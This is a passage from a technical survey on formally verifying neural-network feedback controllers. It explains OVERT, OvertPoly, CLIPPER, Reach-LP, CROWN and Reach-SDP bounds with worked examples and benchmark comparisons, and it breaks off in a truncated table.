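For $x^2$, $h(\alpha, \beta)$ is the average of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With three tangents on $[0, 2]$, the outer ones touch at 0 and 2, and the conditions become $3x_1 = x_2$ and $3x_2 = x_1 + 4$. This gives $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, with the middle tangent touching at $x = 1$.

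| Bound on $x^2$ over $[0, 2]$ | Pieces | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Upper: $2x$ | 1 secant | 1 |
| Upper: $x$, then $3x - 2$ | 2 secants | 0.25 |
| Lower: $0$, then $2x - 1$, then $4x - 4$ | 3 tangents | 0.25 |

#### When the numerical solver misses

OVERT finds the breakpoints with a numerical equation solver, so they may be slightly inaccurate. For secants this only loosens the bound, because a secant between any two points of a convex function is still a valid upper bound. Misplaced tangents also remain valid, but neighbouring ones may no longer meet at the breakpoint. OVERT closes this gap by raising an upper bound to the higher of the two values at the breakpoint, or lowering a lower bound to the lower one. It then shifts every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small $\varepsilon$ to absorb rounding errors.

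### What "optimal" covers

Sidrane and colleagues describe these bounds as optimally tight. The claim applies to a single function of one variable and a fixed number of linear pieces, where tightness is measured by area and the bound must equal the function at both endpoints.

Fixing tangents at both endpoints loosens the bound. Three tangents placed freely on $x^2$ over $[0, 2]$ would touch at 1/3, 1 and 5/3 and leave a largest gap of 0.11 instead of 0.25.

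The proof is also incomplete, because both conditions require only that the derivative is zero, which can also hold at a maximum or a saddle point. Sidrane and colleagues state that they do not prove the secant condition gives a minimum, and that for tangents the proof for arbitrary concave functions is open. In their experience the solutions have been minima. With a single secant breakpoint and convex $f$, it is easy to show that the stationary point is the minimum, because the area is a constant plus $\tfrac{1}{2}(b - a)f(x_1)$ plus a linear term in $x_1$, and is therefore convex. This argument doesn't carry over directly to several breakpoints. The bounds are still sound, because they are valid wherever the breakpoints fall.

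A more practical limit is that the smallest area need not give the tightest reachable set. The one-dimensional plant needs a nonlinear term to show this:

$$x' = x + 2u + 0.1x^2.$$

The controller and the initial set $[-1, 1]$ stay the same. The true next states now range from −0.475 (from $x = 0.5$) to 0.525 (from $x = -0.5$). OVERT replaces $x^2$ with a variable $v$ that lies between piecewise-linear bounds. The MILP encodes the controller exactly and maximizes $x + 2u + 0.1v$.

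| Upper bound on $x^2$ over $[-1, 1]$ | Largest gap | Largest next state |
|---|---|---|
| One secant | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two secants, breakpoint at 0 (smallest area) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Two secants, breakpoint at −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.525 |

The third bound covers 75% more area than the second, but it gives the exact maximum because it touches $x^2$ at the state where the maximum occurs. That state is not known when OVERT constructs its bounds, so area is a reasonable proxy for how tight a bound will be there. If $x$ must stay within 0.6 of zero, the one-secant bound narrowly fails to verify this because the extra $\varepsilon$ pushes the computed maximum past 0.6. Two secants leave a margin of about 0.05. For the minimum, three tangents give a next state of −0.5, slightly below the true −0.475.

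OVERT recomputes its bounds at every time step over the current box. For a quadratic, halving the width of the box cuts the gap between the upper and lower bounds to a quarter with the same number of pieces. A shrinking reachable set therefore tightens the plant's bounds and also fixes more of the network's neurons as active or inactive.

### One program for plant and controller

To put the bounds into a MILP, OVERT writes each one as a single expression. It attaches to every breakpoint a "hat" function, which is 1 at that breakpoint, falls linearly to 0 at its neighbours and stays 0 beyond them. Multiplying each hat by the bound's height at that breakpoint and adding up gives the whole bound. For the two secants above $x^2$ on $[0, 2]$, the sum is

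$$U(x) = \max(0, \min(x,\ 2 - x)) + 4\max(0,\ x - 1).$$

At $x = 1.5$ this gives $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$, which matches $3x - 2$. The encoding uses binary variables for every maximum and minimum, as it does for a ReLU. It also needs bounds on the quantities involved, which OVERT already has from the ranges it tracked during the rewriting.

The lower bound on $x^2$ can be encoded without binary variables, using the linear constraints $v \ge 0$, $v \ge 2x - 1$ and $v \ge 4x - 4$, but the upper bound needs them because the region below two joined secants of a convex function is not convex. OVERT writes both kinds of bound in the same closed form.

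The complete program for one step contains the following:

- the box of current states;
- the network, with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU;
- the sums and piecewise-linear relations that stand for the plant;
- an objective, which is one coordinate of the next state.

The network and the plant's piecewise-linear relations share state variables, so each state stays paired with the command the network computes for it. To analyze several steps symbolically, OVERT repeats the constraints for each step.

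For the pendulum in the experiments, with a time step of 0.1, the program is small:

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + 0.2\sin x_1 + 0.8u,$$

where $x_1$ is the angle and $x_2$ the angular velocity. The sine is the only nonlinear part. An error of 0.02 in its bounds moves the next angular velocity by 0.004.

If the program has a feasible trajectory that violates the requirement, one can simulate the real system from the same starting state to find out whether the violation is real or results from the slack between the bounds. When the bounds are tight, the two trajectories should nearly agree.

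#### Which binary variables cost more

Using more pieces per function tightens the bounds but adds binary variables. Sidrane and colleagues found that the added variables slowed solving less than they expected. Solving time depended much more on the binary variables from the network than on those from the plant. The team could therefore use enough pieces to keep every relative error below 2%.

They report this without explaining it. One likely reason is that the binary variables of a single bound depend heavily on each other. The input of a bound with ten pieces lies in one piece at a time, so the bound has only ten consistent settings, while fifty unstable neurons can have up to $2^{50}$. The timings fit this explanation. For the same TORA plant over the same 15 steps, computing the reachable sets took 232 seconds with a 75-neuron controller and more than 18 hours with the 300-neuron controller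 from the Sherlock experiments.

### OVERT against NNV and dReal

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with two other tools on two small problems. In the first, a network with two layers of 25 neurons controls the pendulum, and the angle must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. In the second, a network with three layers of 25 neurons controls TORA, and the platform's position must stay between −2 and 2 for 15 steps. Each run had a limit of 12 hours.

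NNV (Neural Network Verification) computes reachable sets, as OVERT does. dReal is a general solver for yes-or-no questions about nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, so the fair comparison is with OVERT's yes-or-no mode, which checks whether an unsafe state is reachable without computing the sets.

| Problem | OVERT, sets | NNV, sets | OVERT, yes or no | dReal, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
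| Pendulum, 25 steps | 99 s, proved | 483 s, not proved | 77 s, proved | no answer in 12 h |
| TORA, 15 steps | 232 s, proved | no answer in 12 h | 79 s, proved | 12,655 s, proved |

NNV finished on the pendulum, but its sets were too loose to prove the property. During the first 20 steps they were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. After growing to a size of around $10^6$, they collapsed over the last five steps and no longer contained the true states, probably because of numerical errors. On TORA, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by the eighth step, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the case splits that ReLUs introduce.

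The NNV results need some caution because NNV then supported only continuous-time plants. Sidrane and colleagues wrote the discrete-time version themselves, so the numbers measure their adaptation, which NNV's developers might have built differently. OVERT also used multi-step symbolic problems at steps 10, 20 and 25 of the pendulum run. When it instead enclosed the states in a new box after every step, it could not prove the property either. The symbolic steps therefore account for at least part of OVERT's advantage, and the comparison doesn't show how much the piecewise-linear bounds contributed.

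dReal can handle the sine directly, without piecewise-linear bounds, but it took 160 times as long as OVERT on TORA. Sidrane and colleagues conclude that general nonlinear solvers do not scale to networks. Two problems are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but dReal was slow even on a controller with only 75 neurons.

#### Smooth activations

The method can handle a smooth activation such as tanh by treating each neuron as one more nonlinear function to bound. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on the pendulum with a single layer of 25 tanh neurons, and the sets they computed at step 20 closely matched simulated trajectories. They deliberately kept the network small and do not expect the approach to scale as well as it does for ReLUs. In the paper on CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues report that OVERT's implementation and its direct successor could not handle seven of the 12 problems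 in a 2025 competition suite because both are restricted to ReLU.

### Enclosing several variables at once

That successor, OvertPoly (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025, *Polyhedral Enclosures*), keeps OVERT's bounds for one-variable functions but combines them before the MILP solver starts. It gives the solver a single enclosure of the product as a function of speed and heading, whereas OVERT gives it a chain of relations for the speed, the cosine, the logarithms and the exponential for the solver to combine.

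An enclosure consists of a grid of points with a lower and an upper value at each point. Between grid points, OvertPoly cuts every cell into triangles (simplices, in higher dimensions) and interpolates the values linearly. Algorithm steps for combining two functions on the same grid depend on the operation:

- For a sum, add the lower values and add the upper values at each point.
- For a difference, subtract the upper value of the second function from the lower value of the first, and the lower from the upper.
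- For a product or quotient, reduce both functions to a constant range on each cell and combine the ranges by interval arithmetic. Each grid point then takes the weakest bounds among the cells that touch it.

The rule for products is sound but crude. Suppose $s$ lies in $[1, 2]$, $c$ lies in $[0, 1]$, and the grid has a single cell. The rule then gives the product $sc$ the constant range $[0, 2]$ everywhere. Cutting the cell into four does not tighten the range at the centre, because the centre point belongs to all four cells and takes its lower bound of 0 from one and its upper bound of 2 from another.

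OvertPoly can therefore use McCormick envelopes, four linear inequalities that hold for any product over a box. In the example they are

$$sc \ge c, \qquad sc \ge s + 2c - 2, \qquad sc \le s + c - 1, \qquad sc \le 2c.$$

At the centre, where the true product is 0.75, these give a range of $[0.5, 1]$, and at the corners they are exact. In a five-step run of the car problem, the envelopes reduced the volume of the final reachable set by 56% and increased the running time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

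#### Encoding the enclosure

In the MILP, each grid point $p_j$ gets a weight $\lambda_j \ge 0$, the weights add up to 1, and

$$x = \sum_j \lambda_j p_j, \qquad \sum_j \lambda_j L(p_j) \ \le\ y\ \le\ \sum_j \lambda_j U(p_j).$$

One binary variable per triangle ensures that only the corners of a single triangle have nonzero weights, so a grid of ten by ten cells, which has 200 triangles, needs 200 binary variables. A more compact version numbers the triangles in binary and needs only eight, but adds continuous variables. It cut solving time by 32% on TORA and 16% on the car. Akinwande and colleagues note that these gains are modest given how many binary variables were removed, and infer that the number of binary variables is not what mainly determines solving time.

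OvertPoly also leaves out parts of the plant that do not affect the coordinate it is bounding. A dependency graph records which state variables each update uses, and the MILP for one coordinate includes only the enclosures connected to that coordinate.

#### Speed and tightness

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the published implementation of OVERT, on the same processor. All controllers were ReLU networks.

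| System | State variables | OVERTVerify (s) | OvertPoly (s) | Extra volume with OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| Cruise control, 50 steps | 6 | 111 | 12 | 1.5% |
| TORA, 20 steps | 4 | 984 | 562 | 3.5% |
| Car, 50 steps | 4 | 16,348 | 3,941 | 59% |

OvertPoly was faster on the three harder problems but looser on all four. For the car, the 59% increase in four-dimensional volume is equivalent to an increase of only about 12% on each side. OvertPoly still proved that the car reaches its goal.

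The source of the speed-up differs between problems. On cruise control, where each update uses only two or three of the six state variables, it was the dependency graph. Without the graph, OvertPoly took 186 seconds, longer than OVERTVerify.

On TORA, both tools encode the network identically, and the network accounted for most of the solving time. When Akinwande and colleagues trained new controllers with the same architecture but different weights, both tools finished in about two seconds, several hundred times faster than before.

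The plant's encoding mattered most for the car. The car's controller has 500 neurons, but only five were unstable in the MILP encoding of a 30-step run. The products in the plant were therefore the main difficulty, and treating them differently changed the computation time by a factor of four. OVERT's finding that the plant's binary variables add little computation time thus seems to hold when many neurons are unstable and the plant is simple, but not in general.

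For newly trained car controllers of 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons, OvertPoly was four to seven times faster than OVERTVerify, but its sets were 29% to 134% larger. Neither tool's sets were useful for showing that the car reaches the goal box, because their volumes ranged from 23 to 54 and the box's volume is 0.035.

The method has even more difficulty with products of more variables. Akinwande and colleagues tested an aircraft attitude model with six state variables, whose equations multiply several of them together. OVERTVerify took more than three hours with only three symbolic steps in one problem. OvertPoly took less than three hours even with 20, but its sets were then several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's and possibly too loose to prove anything.

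### Other uses of the enclosures

*Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) also breaks the plant's functions into simpler ones and encloses each in a collection of polytopes. It then merges the collection into one hybrid zonotope, a set representation that uses both continuous and binary variables, and joins it to a neural network controller. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* uses OvertPoly's enclosures for backward analysis, computing which states can lead into a given set.

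CLIPPER keeps the enclosures but drops the MILP. It encloses the plant between two linear functions over the whole box, so that the bounds have the same form as the linear bounds it carries through the network. For any slope $a$, the function

$$a \cdot x + \max_{p}\,\bigl(U(p) - a \cdot p\bigr)$$

lies above the enclosure, where $p$ runs over the grid points. Since every slope is valid, CLIPPER can search for a good one by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

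For $x^2$ on $[0, 2]$ with grid points 0, 1 and 2, the upper values are 0, 1 and 4. Slope 2 gives the single secant $2x$, which has a maximum gap of 1 from $x^2$. If CLIPPER splits the box at $x = 1$, slope 1 on the left half and slope 3 on the right half give two secants with a maximum gap of 0.25. OVERT includes both pieces in the program from the start, whereas CLIPPER adds the second piece only when the first bound is too loose for a proof.

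To measure how much tightness this relaxation loses, Akinwande and colleagues compared it on the car with an OVERT-style version that splits each product into one-variable functions and relaxes those. Neither version could split the box. At step 15, the one-variable version gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume, but it took 88 seconds instead of 12.

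## Computing the next reachable set with linear programs

Reach-LP, a 2021 method by Everett and colleagues for linear plants, encloses the network between two affine functions of its input, so each bound on the next state can be computed by solving a small LP with no binary variables. The longer *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) adds a single formula that can replace each LP, and extends the method to polynomial plants.

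### Affine bounds on the network

The affine bounds come from CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 for verifying networks in isolation. Given a box of inputs, CROWN finds matrices and vectors such that every $x$ in the box satisfies

$$\underline{K}x + \underline{k} \ \le\ F(x)\ \le\ \overline{K}x + \overline{k}.$$

The method first bounds each unstable neuron above by the upper side of its triangle relaxation and below by a line $\alpha z$, where $z$ is the neuron's input and $0 \le \alpha \le 1$. A common rule sets $\alpha = 1$ if the range of $z$ extends further above zero than below it, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the two lines.

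CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the replacement layer by layer until the bound depends only on $x$.

In the one-dimensional example, the controller computes $F = 0.5 - y_1 + y_2$. Over $[-1, 1]$ the first neuron's input lies in $[-0.5, 1.5]$, so its lower line has slope 1. The second neuron's input lies in $[-1.5, 0.5]$, so its lower line has slope 0:

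$$x + 0.5 \le y_1 \le 0.75(x+1), \qquad 0 \le y_2 \le 0.25(x+1).$$

The upper bound on $F$ takes $y_1$ from below and $y_2$ from above, and the lower bound does the opposite:

$$-0.25 - 0.75x \ \le\ F(x)\ \le\ 0.25 - 0.75x.$$

The lines are valid only over each neuron's input range, so CROWN needs those ranges first. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes three stages: interval arithmetic gives rough ranges, extra backward passes tighten them for later layers, and a final backward pass bounds the output. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the computation grows as $m^2n^3$. A faster variant skips the second stage but treats more neurons as unstable.

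A forward pass can also carry linear bounds from the input to the output. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, its bounds are often looser because it relaxes each layer without taking later layers into account.

### One linear program per facet

The plant and its controller are

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + c + w_t, \qquad u_t = F(x_t + \nu_t),$$

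where $w_t$ is process noise and $\nu_t$ is sensor noise. The analysis needs only an interval for each noise component, not its distribution.

The next reachable set will be a box or another polytope with facets in chosen directions, like the templates described earlier. For a direction $a$, written as a row vector, the method bounds $a x_{t+1}$ from above. Without noise, it takes these steps:

1. Compute $aB$, whose entry $(aB)_j$ is the effect of control $j$ in direction $a$.
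2. For each control, take the network's upper bound if $(aB)_j \ge 0$ and its lower bound otherwise. Collect the chosen rows as $K_a x + k_a$.
3. Substitute them into the plant, which gives $a x_{t+1} \le m x_t + n$, with $m = a(A + BK_a)$ and $n = a(Bk_a + c)$.
4. Maximize $m x_t + n$ over the current set.

Using $-a$ in place of $a$ bounds the opposite side.

One LP per facet is enough because the sign of $(aB)_j$ does not depend on the state. The worst value of control $j$ is therefore always at the same bound, upper or lower, and the choice in step 2 holds for the whole set. The method does not need to split into cases over combinations of controls, and the remaining objective is linear in $x_t$. Each LP has only as many variables as the plant has states. The network's size affects only the CROWN pass, which runs once per time step for all facets.

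When the current set is a box with centre $\mathring{x}$ and half-widths $\varepsilon_i$, the maximum has a closed form:

$$\max_{x}\ (m x + n) \;=\; m\mathring{x} + n + \sum_i |m_i|\,\varepsilon_i.$$

For a ball in another norm $p$, the sum becomes the $q$-norm of the numbers $m_i\varepsilon_i$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The formula returns the same sets as an LP solver but is more than ten times faster. On one benchmark with two state variables, the LPs took 0.229 seconds and the formula took 0.017 seconds. If the current set is a general polytope, an LP is still needed, and CROWN computes the network's bounds over a box around the polytope.

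Sensor noise adds the term $aBK_a\nu$, and process noise adds $aw$. Each noise component is set to the end of its interval that makes its term largest, and CROWN's bounds must hold for every possible measurement, not only every state. The formula printed in the longer paper chooses the process noise by the sign of $aB$ instead of $a$. The two signs can differ when $B$ has negative entries, and the bound would then be unsound. This is probably a misprint, because the derivation uses the worst-case noise.

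Suppose the example plant has process noise of up to 0.05 and sensor error of up to 0.1. The measurements $y$ then lie in $[-1.1, 1.1]$, and CROWN's upper bound becomes $0.3 - 0.727y$. The next radius is $0.455 + 0.145 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 1.25$, while the true worst case is 0.65. The second term in the sum is the sensor error after it passes through the controller.

### Affine bounds against the full relaxation

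Without noise, the upper bound on the example's next state is

$$x' \le x + 2(0.25 - 0.75x) = 0.5 - 0.5x,$$

which is largest at $x = -1$, where it equals 1. By symmetry, the next set is $[-1, 1]$, the same as the initial set, so every later step gives a radius of 1 as well. This is much better than passing only the range to the plant. The same affine bounds give an output range of $[-1, 1]$, and combining that with the range of $x$ would give a radius of 3. But the true radius is 0.5, and the affine bounds never get closer to it.

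The reason is the lower line for the first neuron, which gives $y_1 \ge -0.5$ at $x = -1$ although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The bound does not account for the clipping on the left side, so $u = 1$ is feasible and moves the state from −1 to 1. The same happens for any starting radius above 0.5. From $[-0.8, 0.8]$, for example, the computed radius stays at 0.8.

The LP relaxation of the joint problem, which gave 0.75 earlier, keeps $y_1$ and $y_2$ as variables and includes all three sides of each triangle. It maximizes $x + 2(0.5 - y_1 + y_2)$ subject to

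$$y_1 \ge 0, \quad y_1 \ge x + 0.5, \quad y_2 \le 0.25(x+1), \quad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

together with the remaining sides, which do not affect the maximum. At $x = -1$ the constraint $y_1 \ge 0$ now limits the control to 0.5, so the maximum moves to $x = -0.5$. In general, a set of radius $r \ge 0.5$ leads to a set of radius

$$r' = 0.5 + \frac{(r - 0.5)^2}{r},$$

so the radius falls to 0.75, then 0.583, then 0.512. The smaller set tightens the triangles, which makes the next set smaller still. With this LP, each facet requires a problem with a variable for every unstable neuron, while Reach-LP's problem has only the state variables.

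Much of this advantage comes from Reach-LP's fixed choice of lower slope. If the first neuron's lower line has slope $\alpha$, the upper bound on the next state is

$$x' \le 1.5 - \alpha + (1.5 - 2\alpha)x.$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.75, as in the larger LP. The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. A slope of 0.25 was best for the controller's output alone, but here it would give an upper bound of 2.25 on the next state. A tool that tunes its slopes should therefore tune them for the next state rather than for the control.

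### Semidefinite programs

Reach-LP is faster but looser than *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), which uses a semidefinite program (SDP) for the same class of plants. An SDP is like an LP but can also require a matrix of unknowns to be positive semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never negative. SDPs are convex and solvable in polynomial time, but they take much longer to solve than LPs of similar size.

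Reach-SDP describes each ReLU by

$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y^2 = zy.$$

The last equation says that $y(y - z) = 0$, so $y$ is either 0 or $z$. Together the three constraints are exact, with no binary variable. A fourth constraint links pairs of neurons, using the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1:

$$(y_j - y_i)^2 \le (y_j - y_i)(z_j - z_i).$$

These constraints are not convex, so solving a problem with them exactly would be hard. Reach-SDP instead multiplies each constraint by an unknown weight, which must be nonnegative for inequalities, and adds them up. This produces one matrix for the current set, one for the network and one for the claim that $a x_{t+1} \le b$. If the sum of the three matrices is negative semidefinite, the claim holds, because the first two quadratic forms are nonnegative for every state in the current set and its control, so the third cannot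 be positive.

For each facet, one SDP finds the smallest $b$ for which suitable weights exist. The matrices have a row for every state variable and every neuron, so the SDP grows with the network. In higher dimensions, where good facet directions are hard to find, Hu and colleagues recommend enclosing the next set in an ellipsoid instead.

In the running example, $z_1 - z_2 = 1$ for every state. The pair constraint then becomes $(y_1 - y_2)^2 \le y_1 - y_2$, which holds only if $y_1 - y_2$ is between 0 and 1. Since $u = 0.5 - (y_1 - y_2)$, this constraint alone gives the exact output range, which the triangle LP missed.

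The next set is still not exact. The smallest bound on $x'$ is $2.75 - 1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.629$. The SDP limits $x$ through $x^2 \le 1$, but its relaxation enforces this only on average. It therefore allows a mixture of 91% weight on $x = -0.5$ and 9% weight on $x \approx 2.91$, which is far outside the set. The average next state of this mixture is 0.629, equal to the bound. Adding each neuron's input range to the constraints, a refinement Hu and colleagues mention, could tighten the bound.

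| Radius in the running example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reach-SDP | 0.629 | 0.525 | 0.504 |
| LP with full triangles | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.512 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The SDP and the larger LP prove that the state stays within 0.6 of zero from the second step on, but Reach-LP does not.

### The 2021 experiments

The main benchmark is a double integrator, a mass whose controller sets its acceleration:

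$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x_t + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} u_t.$$

The controller has two hidden layers of five ReLUs and imitates model predictive control. Everett and colleagues measured looseness by dividing the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, then subtracting 1. These are the longer paper's results for five time steps.

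| Method | What the plant analysis receives | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | Output range from CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | Output range from interval arithmetic and simulation | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | Affine bounds from CROWN | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-SDP | Quadratic constraints | 42.57 | 207 |

Comparing CL-CROWN with Reach-LP shows how much the link between state and control matters, because both use the same relaxation of the network. They take about the same time, but discarding the slopes, which carry that link, makes the error about 400 times larger.

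Reach-SDP had about an eighth of Reach-LP's error but took about 2,500 times as long. (The paper's caption gives 4,000, which does not match its reported run times.) Everett and colleagues used some of the time saved to split the initial set into 16 cells, which reduced Reach-LP's error to 34 with a run time of 0.26 seconds.

These errors are all large for a five-step horizon. The controller steers the mass towards the origin, so the sampled box probably becomes very small, and even a modest excess is large relative to it. Reach-LP can still prove a requirement that leaves some margin. In the first paper, the goal was a square extending 0.25 from the origin in position and velocity. Of the four methods tested, only plain Reach-LP, without splitting or an SDP, failed to prove that the mass reaches it. The longer paper widened the goal to 0.5 in position, and Reach-LP succeeded.

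The two papers also report different errors for Reach-LP on this system, 848 in the first and 1,590 in the second, while Reach-SDP's error is about 206 in both. Neither paper explains the difference, which may be due to how they handle control limits.

The gap in speed grew with network depth. With ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75. Using more facets tightened the sets, and computation time grew in proportion to the number of facets. The tests used up to 35 facets for two state variables.

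The second example is a quadrotor whose state consists of three positions and three velocities. Its neural network controller has two layers of 32 neurons. The equations of motion contain the tangents of the pitch and roll angles, which Hu and colleagues treated as the control inputs to make the model linear. They enclosed the states in ellipsoids and proved that the quadrotor reaches a target region within one second, but they report no run times.

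Everett and colleagues computed boxes for 12 steps of 0.1 seconds, with sensor noise up to 0.001 and process noise up to 0.005. The computation took 4.89 seconds in the first paper and 0.11 seconds with the closed form. Over the whole horizon, the boxes stayed close enough to the sampled states to be useful. Reach-SDP, as published, has no noise terms, so it gives no guarantee when noise is present.

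The largest test used a model of a component of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables and three controls. Each step requires 540 bounds, and the whole analysis took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer. The paper plots only two of the 270 variables and gives no error measure, so the test is evidence that the method is fast, but not that its bounds are tight.

### Limits on the control

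Real actuators saturate, so the plant receives the network's output clipped to an interval $[u_{\min}, u_{\max}]$. Clipping is neither convex nor concave and does not fit into an LP directly. The first paper clips only the side that matters. If a control has a positive effect in direction $a$, its upper bound becomes

$$\min(\overline{K}x + \overline{k},\ u_{\max}).$$

An LP can maximize this with one extra variable that must stay below both expressions. The shortcut fails if the affine upper bound drops below $u_{\min}$ somewhere in the set, because the real control would then exceed the bound. The tool raises an error in that case.

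For the running example, suppose the motor accepts only commands between −0.5 and 0.5. The control is then at most $\min(0.25 - 0.75x,\ 0.5)$, and the largest next state is 0.667, at $x = -1/3$. This is tighter than the 0.75 from the larger LP because the limit restores the clipping that the affine bounds had lost. The second step gives 0.524.

The longer paper adopts the approach of Hu and colleagues, who append two ReLU layers that compute the clipping exactly, much like the layers of Karg and Lucia. This needs no error check and works with any relaxation, but CROWN must also relax the added ReLUs, which can loosen the bounds. The lower lines of the added ReLUs need slope 0, because with any other slope the relaxed control could exceed the limits that the layers enforce.

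### Polynomial plants

If the plant contains a polynomial term $f(x)$, the sign rule still eliminates the control, but step 4 must maximize $m x + a f(x) + n$, which is NP-hard in general. Everett and colleagues replace products with new variables until every term is at most quadratic. For example, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ becomes $s_1s_2$ with $s_1 = x_1x_2$ and $s_2 = x_3x_4$. They relax the resulting quadratic problem to an SDP, whose optimum is a valid bound.

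For the plant $x' = x + 2u + 0.1x^2$ from the discussion of OVERT, the upper bound is $0.5 - 0.5x + 0.1x^2$, which has its maximum of 1.1 at $x = -1$. The lower bound has its minimum of −0.9 at $x = 1$. The true range is $[-0.475, 0.525]$. The relaxation is exact for this quadratic, so all the excess comes from the affine bounds on the network. OVERT's two secants gave a maximum of 0.55 because its MILP encodes the network exactly.

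The published test uses a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose restoring force includes a cubic term, over six steps of 0.3 seconds. The computed sets contained all sampled states but were looser than those for linear plants. The extension also loses Reach-LP's main advantage, because each facet requires an SDP rather than a linear program.

### The same recipe in current tools

Several newer methods still bound the network and substitute the result into the plant, mostly changing how they choose and combine the bounds.

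#### The whole step as one graph

Reach-LP bounds each control separately, which can lose the relation between two controls. Suppose a neuron outputs $y$, one control equals $y$, another equals $-y$, and the plant adds both to the state. The controls always sum to zero. But for an upper bound on the state, the sign rule uses the upper line for $y$ in the first control and the lower line in the second, so the bound includes the gap between the two lines.

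Treating the plant as another layer of the network avoids this, because the backward pass then reaches the neuron with a combined weight of zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compute one-step reachable sets this way in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The user writes the closed loop as an ordinary PyTorch function, and the verifier relaxes every operation in it, including nonlinear ones such as a sine in the plant. The method therefore handles nonlinear plants without an SDP, but each nonlinear operation adds relaxation error.

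#### Optimized slopes and neuron splits

Li and colleagues describe a verifier that builds on α-CROWN's search for good slopes. Because the objective can be the next state, the search would move both the slope and the bound from 1 towards 0.75 in the running example.

If 0.75 is still too loose, the verifier can split the second neuron, as the MILP solver did, and well-chosen slopes then give the exact bound of 0.5. In other networks, as Akinwande and colleagues note, a split alone may not tighten the bounds, because linear bound propagation relaxes each neuron separately and does not carry the condition "this neuron is off" to the rest of the network. β-CROWN adds that condition to the bound with a multiplier, which it optimizes together with the slopes.

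GPUs make these repeated bound computations practical. Li and colleagues report that one GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

#### A shared slope

The upper and lower bounds on the example controller happen to have the same slope, so they can be written as

$$u \in -0.75x + [-0.25,\ 0.25].$$

This is a polynomial rule of degree 1, the kind Sherlock obtained by regression and an MILP. The regression line had a smaller error interval, ±0.1875, and gave a next radius of 0.75 instead of 1, but CROWN's bounds take only a few matrix multiplications.

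*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* makes CROWN use the same slope for its upper and lower bounds, so that the network's output is always enclosed by a linear function plus an interval. Tools for nonlinear differential equations can use this form. CROWN accepts only linear inputs, so the method first encloses any quadratic terms in the incoming set in an interval.

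#### Intervals that keep the link

Interval methods can also keep the link between state and control. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares two ways of using affine bounds for a linear plant. The first bounds the effects of the plant and the controller separately, then adds the bounds. The second adds the plant's matrix to the controller's slopes before separating positive from negative coefficients.

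In the running example, the plant's coefficient is 1 and the controller contributes $2 \times (-0.75) = -1.5$. Treating these two terms separately multiplies the radius by $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$. With the constant of 0.5, the next radius is 3, the same as when only the controller's output range is passed. Adding the coefficients first gives −0.5 and a next radius of 1, the same as Reach-LP, and takes almost no extra time.

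#### Faster bounds for exact methods

Exact methods use CROWN differently, to find a range for each neuron. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact reachable sets for controllers with internal memory, using an encoding that requires these ranges. Finding the tightest ranges would take two MILPs per neuron, which quickly becomes intractable as layers widen, so the method computes them with CROWN on a GPU instead. The reachable sets remain exact because the ranges, like the constant $M$ in a MILP, have to be valid but do not have to be tight.

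## Choosing the horizon, the splits and the direction of the analysis

Even with the same one-step tool, proof time depends on how the analyst uses it. For one TORA controller, the same encoding took under nine minutes in one arrangement and over 18 hours in another. The analyst must decide how many steps to put into one optimization problem, whether to compute the reachable set at all, how finely to split the initial set, and whether to start from the initial states or from the states to avoid or reach.

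### How many steps to solve at once

Concretizing after every step is fastest, while keeping every step symbolic until the last gives the tightest bounds. Sidrane and colleagues warn that a fully symbolic analysis severely limits the horizon, because each extra step adds about the same number of constraints.

In the one-dimensional example the choice makes no difference. The next set is an interval, and the analysis stores intervals, so restarting from one loses nothing. With two or more state variables, the wrapping effect can add states. For the plant that rotates its state by 45° per step, the result depends on where the boxes fall:

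| Steps at which the analysis restarts from a box | Longest problem | Half-width at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 step | 16 |
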